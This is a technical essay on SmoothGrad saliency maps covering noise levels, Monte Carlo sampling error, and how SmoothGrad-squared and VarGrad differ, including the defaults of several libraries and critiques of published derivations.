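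SmoothGrad differentiates the score of the original class even when the network assigns the noisy copies to another class. If the network labels most noisy copies of a gazelle image as doormats, the map shows what affects the gazelle score on images classified as doormats. This is still the correct gradient of the smoothed model, but it is not what most people who look at the map want to know.

### Checking the model on noisy copies

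One can measure the network's accuracy on labelled images with noise added at each candidate level. This takes almost no extra computation, because the forward passes that SmoothGrad needs already produce predictions. If accuracy falls sharply, the smoothed model reflects the network's behaviour on images it can't classify accurately.

For a single image, the corresponding figure is the share of noisy copies that keep the original predicted class. With 50 copies and a true share of 80 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80 percent from 30. The class with the highest average score over the copies is also worth checking, because it is the smoothed model's prediction when SmoothGrad uses raw scores.

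Predictive entropy adds a measure of uncertainty. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ when 1,000 classes share it equally. A prediction with 90 percent on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of about 1.0. It helps to compute the entropy both for each noisy copy and for the average prediction. If the network confidently assigns half of the copies to one class and half to another, each copy's entropy is near 0, but the average prediction has an entropy of about 0.69. Low entropy alone does not show that the noise level is acceptable, because a network can be confidently wrong about an image that is mostly noise.

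There is no accepted cutoff for any of these figures. I would not use a noise level to explain the original prediction if it changes the predicted class of most copies. If it changes fewer, I would report how many alongside the map.

### Pixels outside the valid range

Gaussian noise also pushes some pixel values outside the range a photograph can contain. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20 percent noise and 50 copies, and found out-of-range values for every photograph, with an average of 12.62 percent of values out of range. For a purely black or purely white pixel, half of the noisy values are expected to fall out of range.

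Clipping the noisy copies back into the valid range changes the smoothed model. A black pixel stays at 0 in half of the copies and rises in the others, so at 15 percent noise its average over all copies rises by 0.06, while the average for a white pixel falls by the same amount. The noisy copies therefore have less contrast than the original.

The result also depends on whether one differentiates with respect to the image before or after clipping. Suppose the score is linear and a black pixel has weight $w$. Differentiating with respect to the image before clipping gives $w$ for copies in which noise raised the pixel and 0 for copies in which clipping kept it at black, for an average of $w/2$. Differentiating with respect to the clipped image gives $w$ every time. Only the first is the gradient of the clipped, smoothed model. Two programs that both clip to the valid range can therefore give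 values that differ by a factor of two at every black or white pixel.

Noise with a limited range is another option. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as smoothing with a kernel that need not be Gaussian. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2024) derives gradient estimates for noise that doesn't cover all possible values and whose density need not be differentiable. But pixels near the limits of the valid pixel range would still cross them unless their noise were narrower than other pixels' noise.

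AdaptGrad narrows it. At the setting that Zhou and colleagues recommend, the standard deviation for each value is its distance to the nearer limit divided by 2.24:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max}-x_i)}{2.24}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel receives 22 percent noise, a pixel at 0.1 receives 4.5 percent, and a black or white pixel receives none. If pixel values are evenly spread, this reduces the expected share of noisy values that fall out of range from 16 percent to under 2 percent. Zhou and colleagues report that it also removes almost all the visible speckle.

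I doubt that out-of-range values explain the speckle. Zhou and colleagues define "inherent noise" as the probability of leaving the range, so AdaptGrad, which is built to stay inside it, has less inherent noise by definition, however its maps look. Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 doesn't make a noisy photograph more natural. AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall, about as much as SmoothGrad at 13 percent for evenly spread pixel values, so comparing it with SmoothGrad at 20 percent changes both the amount of noise and whether the noisy values stay in range. Two of the paper's four measures, sparseness and the entropy of the map, describe how the map looks rather than how faithful it is.

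In a pure black-and-white drawing, every pixel is at its minimum or maximum value and receives no noise, so AdaptGrad returns the raw gradient. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case because most of their pixels are exactly black. The noise levels also depend on the image, so the average is the gradient of a smoothed model only if one holds these levels fixed, and each image then has its own smoothed model.

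### The noise level as a filter

The rippled line of the previous section suggests a more general way to think about $\sigma$. Suppose the score contains a wave of height $A$ and frequency $\omega$ as the input moves. Taking the gradient multiplies the wave by $\omega$, which exaggerates fast ripples, while the averaging shrinks them as before. The wave's contribution to a SmoothGrad map is at most

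$$A\,\omega\,e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

For changes of a given height, SmoothGrad's response is largest at the frequency $\omega = 1/\sigma$, a wavelength of $2\pi\sigma$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) calls the combination of taking gradients and averaging them a band-pass filter, since it weakens both very slow and very fast changes. At 1 percent noise, SmoothGrad responds most to changes that repeat every 0.06 along one pixel's brightness scale. At 15 percent, the wavelength is 0.94, nearly the whole scale from black to white. "Frequency" here refers to how quickly the score changes as pixel values change, not to fine texture in the picture.

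Changing the filter can reverse the order of two pixels. Take

$$S(x) = 0.05\sin(40x_1) + x_2$$

at $x = 0$. The raw slopes are 2 and 1, so the first pixel ranks higher. With $\sigma = 0.01$ they are 1.85 and 1, but with $\sigma = 0.05$ they are 0.27 and 1. Both rankings are correct for their own smoothed model. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to adjust the settings until a map matches what they think it should show. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, for example, picked the SmoothGrad settings that gave the best maps. That did little harm there, because they were testing whether explanations leak a model's inner workings, but in an explanation it would favour the smoothed model that agrees with the viewer.

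Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a rule to replace this judgement. They compute the average squared gradient at each noise level, multiply it by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and choose the level at which the product is largest. In their theory, the filter best matches the frequencies present in the classifier at this level. They call the level "optimal", meaning that it extracts the most information, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

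However, the theory mistakenly applies the filter to squared gradients, when it holds for the average of signed ones. For $f(x) = \sin(\omega x)$, the theory's formula tends to zero as $\sigma$ grows, but the true average squared slope tends to $\omega^2/2$, because squaring removes the sign changes that make slopes cancel. Multiplied by $\sigma^{5/2}$, the true average grows without limit, so there is no best $\sigma$. The experiments on photographs did show a peak, but they used a weighted average of the image and noise, so the image fades as the noise grows. The best value of 0.5 for one photograph is therefore not the same as 50 percent noise in SmoothGrad.

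Their second proposal, SpectralLens, removes the need to choose a noise level by averaging the squared gradients over levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise level at which each pixel's value peaks. This seems more useful to me than a single best level because it shows how a pixel's importance depends on the scale, and it doesn't need the faulty formula.

Tests do not show a clear advantage for either proposal. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a lower score means a better ranking. On ImageNet, squared gradients scored 0.157 with the conventional 10 percent noise, 0.169 with SpectralLens, and 0.187 with the noise level chosen for each image. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that choosing the level for each image helped on Food101, a set of food photographs, but they also note the extra computation needed to calculate gradients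 at many noise levels.

The right level may also depend on the purpose. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* finds that smoothing can make maps more stable when the network is retrained on different data. This favors more noise when studying the objects in the photographs, because the quirks of one trained network are then a nuisance. Someone debugging that network, however, may be looking for those quirks. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the faithfulness lost through smoothing by the gap between the typical frequencies of the original model and the smoothed one. When the relevant objects are known in advance, as in the synthetic CLEVR-XAI images, one can try a range of noise levels and score each map.

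### How large the Monte Carlo error is

Computing the average exactly by brute force is infeasible, because even two possible noise values per input entry would give $2^{150{,}528}$ images. SmoothGrad instead averages over a random sample, so every entry of the map has a sampling error.

Consider one entry of the gradient. Let $m$ be its true average over the noise and $s$ its standard deviation from one noisy copy to the next. The copies are independent, so the sum of $n$ derivatives has variance $ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$, which gives

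$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat M) = \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the mean gradient is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the mean itself, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 24 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes $(1/0.02)^2 = 2{,}500$ copies.

A suitable $n$ also depends on $\sigma$, because more noise makes the true map smoother but can make the estimate rougher. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the smoothed slope at $\sigma = 0.01$ is 7.07 and the spread is 4.5, so 40 copies give a standard error of 10 percent of the slope. At $\sigma = 0.05$ the smoothed slope is 1 and the spread is 7.1. The same relative accuracy then takes 5,000 copies, and with 50 copies the standard error is as large as the slope.

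One can estimate $s$ from the gradients already computed, by keeping a running sum of their squares. A simple check on the whole map is to run SmoothGrad twice with different random noise and correlate the two signed maps. If $V$ is the variance of the true values across pixels, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r = \frac{V}{V + s^2/n}.$$

With $V = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, the correlation between two runs is 0.33 with 50 copies each and 0.96 with 2,500. The formula implies that raising the correlation from $r$ to $R$ takes $R(1-r)/\big(r(1-R)\big)$ times as many copies, so going from 0.33 to 0.95 takes 38 times as many, or about 1,900 instead of 50.

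### What a short run displays

Sampling error on a signed map looks like static. Taking the absolute value or the square, as most people do for photographs, turns part of the static into a pattern. The expected square of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat M^2] = m^2 + \frac{s^2}{n},$$

because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. In the example with $m = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $n = 50$, this is $0.01 + 0.02$, so two thirds of the expected squared value comes from the spread of the gradients and one third from their mean.

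This can change which pixel looks more important. Suppose pixel A's gradient has a true average of 0 and a spread of 1, and pixel B's has an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2. After averaging 50 copies, the expected absolute value is 0.11 for A and about 0.10 for B, so A looks slightly brighter even though the smoothed model doesn't respond to it. If gradients fluctuate more on the object than in the background, averaging only a few copies will highlight the object partly because of those fluctuations.

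Averaging over pixels or images doesn't remove the extra brightness, because it is always positive. Beylier and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 copies, took absolute values, and summed them within objects such as the ball and paddle in the video game Pong. SmoothGrad put more than 60 percent of its total on the background. Some of this could be sampling error, though the raw gradient and a perturbation method also put more than 60 percent there.

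One can easily correct a squared map by subtracting the estimated $s^2/n$, or by splitting the copies into two halves and multiplying the two average gradients. The product equals $m^2$ on average because the errors in the halves are independent. One should also correlate repeated runs before taking absolute values, because a shared pattern of spread can make two absolute maps agree well.

### Is 50 enough?

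Smilkov and colleagues used 10 percent noise and saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies. Zhou and colleagues reported that the map for an image of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 copies with 20 percent noise. They still saw speckle at 100 copies and attributed it to out-of-range pixels, because more sampling no longer seemed to help.

But a map that has stopped changing visibly may not have converged. Going from 50 to 100 copies reduces the standard error by only 29 percent, and halving it takes 200 copies. Sampling error could explain at least part of the speckle that Zhou and colleagues saw.

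*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) is the most direct test of how the number of copies affects the maps. It used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and two common networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, along with versions of both trained to resist small adversarial changes. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.15, it compared maps made from 50 copies with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps were almost identical for the robust networks. They were consistently less similar for the regular networks, though they could look stable to the eye. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the maps from 50 and 800 copies was over five times larger for the regular ResNet than for the robust one.

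The $s/\sqrt n$ formula predicts this result if gradients fluctuate less in robust networks. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues added noise to the images and found that the robust networks' raw gradients changed much less. A sample count that works for one network can therefore be too small for another, even at the same noise level.

They also found that as $n$ grew, the SmoothGrad maps of the regular ResNet came to resemble the raw gradient of the robust ResNet, with one similarity measure rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. They took this as a sign that denoising can mislead, since the two networks are different. I think they blame the sample count too much. More copies only bring the map closer to the gradient of the smoothed model, which depends on $\sigma$ but not on $n$, and removing static from a map raises its similarity to anything that shares its structure. Their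 warning still applies to the noise level, because a sufficiently smoothed ResNet may well resemble a robust network more than it resembles the original ResNet.

The maps were also highly sensitive to $\sigma$. Bansal and colleagues found that, for attribution methods in general, accuracy scores averaged over a dataset don't reflect how much individual maps change with the settings. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the map for any one photograph is reliable.

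### A guarantee for the whole map

Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound on the number of copies needed for the whole map. Let $M$ be the greatest length the raw gradient ever has, and let $d$ be the number of input values. Their Proposition 1 says that if

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

for some fixed constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the distance between the estimated map and the exact one is at most $\epsilon$. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, while the number of pixels enters only through a logarithm.

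Their proof doesn't quite establish this. It requires each entry to be accurate to within $\epsilon/\sqrt d$, and the bound they apply to single entries would need about $d$ times as many copies to guarantee that. For a photograph this is a factor of 150,000. The proposition is true all the same, and one can see why by treating the gradient as a single vector. The variances of its entries add up to at most $M^2$, so the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and exact maps is at most

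$$\frac{M}{\sqrt n},$$

with no $d$ in it. A standard concentration inequality for vectors then gives a high-probability version with $8(M/\epsilon)^2\ln(2/\delta)$ copies. An error of at most a tenth of $M$, with 95 percent probability, takes about 3,000.

The guarantee bounds the error relative to $M$, the length of the longest raw gradient, so the error can still be large relative to the smoothed gradient. If cancellation makes the smoothed gradient ten times shorter than $M$, an error of $M/10$ is as large as the smoothed gradient.

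Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer copies in experiments than the theory suggests, and SmoothGrad's stability levelled off at about 200 copies. But their networks had at most 15 inputs, so these results are a poor guide to how many copies a photograph needs. SmoothGrad converged more slowly on a less thoroughly trained network, with 86 percent accuracy instead of 96, so the quality of the model seems to matter too.

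### Cost and cheaper estimates

On hardware that computes 500 gradients a second, 50 copies take a tenth of a second and 2,500 take five seconds. Five seconds is tolerable for one photograph, but processing the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take almost three days with 2,500 copies per image, compared with about an hour and a half with 50. Certificates for explanations can require 8,192 samples per image.

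A cheap trick is to use noise in pairs, adding $\varepsilon$ to one copy and $-\varepsilon$ to the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two derivatives, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{n}(1+\rho),$$

so pairing helps when the derivatives tend to move in opposite directions. For a ReLU exactly at its kink, one copy of each pair has slope 0 and the other has slope 1, and a single pair gives the exact answer of one half. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the two slopes are always equal, so the second copy is wasted. Which case is closer to a real network is easy to measure from a few pairs.

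Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random noise with points that cover the space more evenly. For smooth functions of a few variables, the error can fall almost in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The improvement may be smaller for SmoothGrad, because a photograph has 150,000 variables and the gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous.

In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) propose SmoothDiff, which they report is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of its layers' derivatives. SmoothDiff splits the expected derivative across the network and handles only the nonlinear parts, since the linear parts have the same derivative for every noisy copy.

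The one-hidden-layer formula shows why this can save so much, since it needs only the fraction of copies for which each unit is on. In deeper networks, multiplying the layers' averages can give the wrong answer, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. For example, if two ReLUs are applied in a row, $\max(0, \max(0,u))$, with noise centred on $u = 0$, each has an average slope of one half. Multiplying these averages gives a quarter, but the true average slope of the pair is one half, because the two units always switch on together. An estimator that averages layer by layer can therefore have a bias that remains however many samples are used, so it makes sense to compare it with a long SmoothGrad run on a few images before relying on it.

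### Setting and reporting both values

1. Choose several noise levels before looking at any maps, for example 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the input range. Convert them to the units in which the program adds the noise.
2. At each level, measure accuracy on labelled images. For the image in question, record the share of copies that keep the predicted class, the smoothed model's own prediction and the predictive entropy. Drop the levels at which the prediction no longer holds, or say plainly that the map concerns a model with a different prediction.
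3. At each remaining level, make two signed maps from independent noise and correlate them. Increase $n$ until they reach a correlation fixed in advance, such as 0.95. If that costs too much, report the correlation reached.
4. Show the maps for more than one noise level. If the important pixels change from one to the next, report the change instead of choosing the map that looks best.
5. Report $\sigma$ as a standard deviation and as a fraction of the range, and state whether the noise went in before or after preprocessing and whether the program clipped the copies. Give $n$, the output differentiated (score or probability), and the point at which any absolute value or square came in.

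## Averages, squares and variances of the noisy gradients

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from the noisy copies, SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of those gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The three methods can rank the same pixels in different orders, and several widely used programs compute squares or absolute values under the name SmoothGrad.

### Three summaries of the same samples

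Take one input value, and let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the derivatives of the class score with respect to it at the $n$ noisy copies. The three methods compute

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_k, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_k^2, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n (g_k - \bar g)^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is SmoothGrad, $Q$ is SmoothGrad-squared and $V$ is VarGrad. Expanding the square in $V$ gives

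$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_k^2 - 2\bar g\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_k + \bar g^2 = Q - 2\bar g^2 + \bar g^2,$$

and therefore

$$Q = V + \bar g^2.$$

The mean square equals the variance plus the squared mean. This holds exactly for any number of noisy copies and for the true averages over all possible noise. For the third pixel of the toy image, the four derivatives were 0, 4, 0 and 0, so $\bar g = 1$, $Q = 4$ and $V = 3$.

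$V$ is also the $s^2$ of the previous section, so dividing a VarGrad map by the sample count gives the squared standard error of the SmoothGrad map made from the same copies.

$Q$ and $V$ are in squared units, which increases the contrast of a map. If one pixel's derivatives are three times as large as another's, that pixel is nine times as bright. Seo and colleagues noticed that VarGrad maps looked particularly sparse, and the squaring may account for part of that. Taking the square root removes the added contrast without changing the ranking of the pixels.

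### Where the two variants came from

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper they later expanded into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They defined VarGrad in passing as a variance counterpart of SmoothGrad and credited the idea to Jaime Smith in the acknowledgements. They gave no argument for why a highly variable derivative should indicate an important pixel.

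*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-squared as an unpublished variant and notes that it was the default in the released SmoothGrad code. It is still the default in Google PAIR's *Saliency Library*, where the function for smoothed maps has a `magnitude` option that is on unless the user turns it off. Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency* reproduces the code, in which this option squares each gradient before averaging. Smilkov and colleagues released the code behind their figures, so some of the published maps may show averaged squares, even though the formula in their paper averages signed gradients.

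The name "SmoothGrad Squared" is also used for two different quantities. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites Hooker and colleagues for the method but defines it as the square of the average gradient, $\bar g^2$, instead of the average of the squared gradients. Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives VarGrad.

### One function, three rankings

A function of three features is enough to make the methods disagree:

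$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3|x_2|,$$

where the third feature, $x_3$, has no effect. Take an input with $x_2 = 0$. The derivative for $x_1$ is 2 at every noisy copy, and the derivative for $x_3$ is always 0. For $x_2$ it is +3 when the noise is positive and −3 when the noise is negative, which happens equally often. With unlimited copies and any noise level, the results are as follows.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
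|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 9 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks $x_1$ first and gives $x_2$ the same value as $x_3$, which the function ignores. VarGrad ranks $x_2$ first and gives $x_1$ the same value as $x_3$. SmoothGrad-squared ranks $x_2$ first, $x_1$ second and $x_3$ third.

All three rankings are correct, but the methods measure different things. SmoothGrad measures how much the output rises on average when a feature increases slightly. For $x_2$, the output rises on half of the copies and falls by the same amount on the other half. SmoothGrad-squared measures the size of the change regardless of direction, and the square root of its value for $x_2$ is 3, the size of the slope on every copy. VarGrad measures how much the effect of a small increase varies between copies, and for $x_1$ the effect is always the same.

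A value of zero therefore means something different in each map. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad-squared is zero only if the feature has no effect on the score anywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space and the score has no jumps. VarGrad is zero if each unit of the feature changes the score by a fixed amount, however large. SmoothGrad is zero whenever the positive and negative gradients cancel. SmoothGrad-squared is the safest of the three for finding features that a model ignores.

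Moving $x_2$ away from the kink changes two of its three values.

| $x_2$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| $\sigma$ | 2.05 | 9 | 4.81 |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.86 | 9 | 0.80 |
| $3\sigma$ | 2.99 | 9 | 0.05 |

The function is equally steep in $x_2$ in every row, but VarGrad falls because fewer noisy copies cross the kink. A pixel that is dim in a VarGrad map may therefore still have a strong and steady effect on the score.

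### What VarGrad measures

For a smooth score, a Taylor expansion shows what makes the derivatives vary. Write $g_i(x)$ for the derivative with respect to pixel $i$ at $x$, and $H_{ij}$ for the second derivative of the score with respect to pixels $i$ and $j$, which is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ moves. For small noise,

$$g_i(x+\varepsilon) \approx g_i(x) + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j.$$

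The term $g_i(x)$ is the same for every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2.$$

To leading order, VarGrad for a pixel is the noise variance times the sum of the squared second derivatives of $S$ with respect to that pixel and every pixel, itself included. The sum therefore includes interactions with other pixels as well as the pixel's own curvature. For $S = x_1x_2$, the formula is exact and gives $\sigma^2$ for both features at every input. At $x = (5,\ 0.1)$, SmoothGrad gives 0.1 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, a fifty-fold difference that is absent from the VarGrad map.

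A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its VarGrad map is blank even if one weight is 100 and another is 1. *Sanity Checks* (Adebayo et al.) shows that SmoothGrad returns the weights of such a model exactly. The VarGrad map also depends on which output one differentiates. Suppose a two-class model turns the linear score $w\cdot x$ into a probability $p(w\cdot x)$. The derivative of the probability for feature $i$ is $w_i\,p'(w\cdot x)$, so VarGrad is $w_i^2$ times the variance of $p'$. That variance is the same for every feature, so VarGrad now ranks the features by the size of their weights.

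For a ReLU network the formula wrongly predicts a blank map, because it misses the kinks, as the Taylor series for SmoothGrad does. A lower bound in terms of the Gaussian-smoothed model still holds:

$$V_i \ge \sigma^2\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial^2 S_\sigma}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

The bound comes from fitting a straight line to the derivative $g_i(x+\varepsilon)$ as a function of the noise. The slopes of the best fit are the smoothed model's second derivatives, by the covariance form of the smoothed gradient. The right-hand side is therefore the variance that the fit accounts for, which can't exceed the total variance. For $x_2$ in the three-feature function, the bound is 5.73 at the kink and VarGrad is 9. The remaining 3.27 comes from the derivative's jump between −3 and +3, which a straight line can't fit exactly.

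VarGrad is also useful for judging how far to rely on a SmoothGrad map. The variance of the score itself across noisy copies lies between two limits:

$$\sigma^2\sum_i \bar g_i^2 \;\le\; \operatorname{Var}[S(x+\varepsilon)] \;\le\; \sigma^2\sum_i Q_i.$$

Here $\bar g_i$ and $Q_i$ are the exact averages over all noise. The lower limit is the part of the score's variance that the best straight-line fit explains, and the upper limit comes from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. The gap between them is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the VarGrad map. In the three-feature example the limits are $4\sigma^2$ and $13\sigma^2$, and the true variance is about $7.3\sigma^2$. The SmoothGrad map describes nearly all of the score's variation under the noise when the VarGrad total is small compared with the SmoothGrad-squared total, but it may miss much of that variation when the VarGrad total is relatively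 large.

### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

Seo and colleagues expanded VarGrad as a series and found that it contains only higher derivatives. They concluded that "VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score function", and *Sanity Checks* repeats the claim in its appendix.

Adding a linear function $c\cdot x$ to the score shifts each pixel's derivative by the same amount at every noisy copy, so the variance doesn't change. The right choice of $c$ can therefore give the gradient at the original input $x$ any value without changing the VarGrad map. This means that the gradient at $x$ doesn't determine VarGrad.

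But Seo and colleagues also said that VarGrad "is not related to the saliency map", which doesn't follow, because the two maps can highlight the same pixels even if the formula for VarGrad has no gradient term. In the two-class model above, the gradient is proportional to $w_i$ and VarGrad to $w_i^2$, so they rank the features identically. Something similar could happen in an image classifier, where a pixel with large weights in the first layer would tend to have large derivatives that also vary a lot. Correlating the two maps across pixels would test this, but Seo and colleagues didn't report doing so.

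The series is also wrong beyond its leading term. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms, but Seo and colleagues included only those between odd and even powers of the noise, which are zero. They left out those between two different odd powers or two different even powers, which can be nonzero. For the score $-\cos x$ at $x = 0$, the slope is $\sin x$, and with $\sigma = 1$ their terms add up to about 1.49. The true variance is 0.43, and the variance of a number between −1 and 1 can't exceed 1. The missing covariances don't involve the gradient at $x$ either, so the narrow claim still holds for smooth functions after the correction. For ReLU networks, the shift argument supports the claim better because it needs only first derivatives.

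Seo and colleagues also cautiously conjectured that higher derivatives are correlated with reasonable explanations. A linear model is a counterexample, since its weights explain it completely and its higher derivatives are all zero. The conjecture might still hold for deep networks in practice, but the series gives no reason to expect it.

### Absolute values before and after the average

The signed SmoothGrad average is the gradient of the smoothed model. Taking its absolute value for display loses nothing if the signed average is kept, but taking absolute values before averaging produces a map that is no longer that gradient.

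The size of the difference depends on how often the derivative changes sign. Let $P$ be the total of the positive derivatives divided by $n$, and let $N$ be the total size of the negative ones divided by $n$. Then

$$|\bar g| = |P - N|, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n |g_k| = P + N,$$

and the two differ by twice the smaller of $P$ and $N$. If a pixel's derivative has the same sign at every copy, the order doesn't matter. In the three-feature example, taking absolute values after averaging gives $(2, 0, 0)$, and taking them before gives $(2, 3, 0)$.

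Averaged absolute values, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad are not gradients of the smoothed model. Multiplying the score by −1 changes the sign of the smoothed model and its gradient, but leaves these three maps unchanged.

They need not be the gradient of any other model either. In a true gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which entry 1 changes with $x_2$ equals the rate at which entry 2 changes with $x_1$, because both are the same second derivative. For $S = x_1x_2$, the exact SmoothGrad-squared map is

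$$(x_2^2 + \sigma^2,\; x_1^2+\sigma^2).$$

The two rates, $2x_2$ and $2x_1$, differ unless the features are equal, so no function has this map as its gradient. SmoothGrad's match with a straight-line fit and the bounds on how fast its map can change therefore don't automatically apply to the squared and absolute versions.

### What is lost with the sign

A signed map shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Losing the sign may matter little for photographs, but with a table of medical measurements, a reader may mainly want to know whether a higher value raises or lowers the score.

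Squaring removes the signs, so one also can't compare classes by subtracting their maps. With signed gradients, the map for "cat score minus dog score" is the cat map minus the dog map. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +3 for both classes in every noisy copy. Brightening the pixel then raises both scores equally, and the signed difference is 0. If the derivative is +3 for cat and −3 for dog, the signed difference is 6. SmoothGrad-squared gives 9 for both classes in both cases, so subtracting the squared maps gives 0 each time. To use squared gradients to explain why a network chose one class over another, one has to subtract the scores before differentiating.

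Discarding the sign can also make the maps of two very different networks look alike. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, the signed maps from Integrated Gradients soon had almost no rank correlation with the originals. With absolute values, the correlation stayed much higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the image, which helps to preserve the outline, so the effect may be weaker for SmoothGrad-squared.

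### When the squared and variance maps nearly coincide

SmoothGrad-squared exceeds VarGrad by $\bar g^2$, the square of the mean gradient, so the two are nearly equal when $\bar g^2$ is a small fraction of the mean square. For example, if the noisy gradients have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad-squared is 1.01 and VarGrad is 1.00.

Hooker and colleagues found that the two maps looked alike on their images and highlighted whole objects. They suggested that the mean gradient is often much smaller than the mean squared gradient. But a gradient and its square have different units, so the mean squared gradient should be compared with the square of the mean gradient. Rescaling the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255 divides the gradient by 255 but its square by about 65,000, so their comparison could give either result for the same network, depending on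 the pixel scale.

The noise level affects how close the two maps are. For the rippled line at $x = 0$, the squared mean makes up 71 percent of the mean square when $\sigma = 0.01$ and only 2 percent when $\sigma = 0.05$. On a linear model, the squared mean makes up all of the mean square, so the VarGrad map is blank.

If the squared mean is only a few percent of the mean square, a SmoothGrad-squared map shows almost only the fluctuation of the gradient, which SmoothGrad was designed to average away. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which maps the variance, both far outperformed signed SmoothGrad in the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues. For such images, that result is not evidence that the fluctuations are meaningless. The agreement between the two maps is not independent confirmation, because the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the maps must nearly match when the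 squared mean is this small.

### What current libraries compute

The documentation and source code of four libraries show how much their defaults differ. MONAI is for medical imaging, tf-keras-vis makes visualisations for Keras models, and Captum provides explanation methods for PyTorch. The last column gives the result for the three-feature function, ignoring sampling error and any rescaling for display.

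| Library | Default operation | Copies | Noise level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Average of squares | 25 | 15% of range | (4, 9, 0) |
| MONAI | Root of summed squares, divided by $n$ | 25 | 15% of range | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| tf-keras-vis | Average of absolute values | 0 | 20% of range | (2, 3, 0) |
| Captum, with its `Saliency` method | Average of absolute values | 5 | $\sigma = 1.0$ | (2, 3, 0) |

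tf-keras-vis defaults to 0 copies, so it computes the plain gradient unless the user turns on smoothing. The table gives its result with smoothing on. None of the four defaults returns SmoothGrad's $(2, 0, 0)$.

PAIR advises users to choose a two-colour display when the sign matters, but with `magnitude` on, no values are negative. PAIR's example of combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients leaves the option on, so it also averages squares.

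MONAI takes the square root of the summed squares and then divides by $n$, which gives the root-mean-square gradient divided by $\sqrt n$. Going from 25 to 100 copies therefore halves every value in the map. The values rank in the same order as in SmoothGrad-squared, but their brightness isn't comparable between maps made with different numbers of copies.

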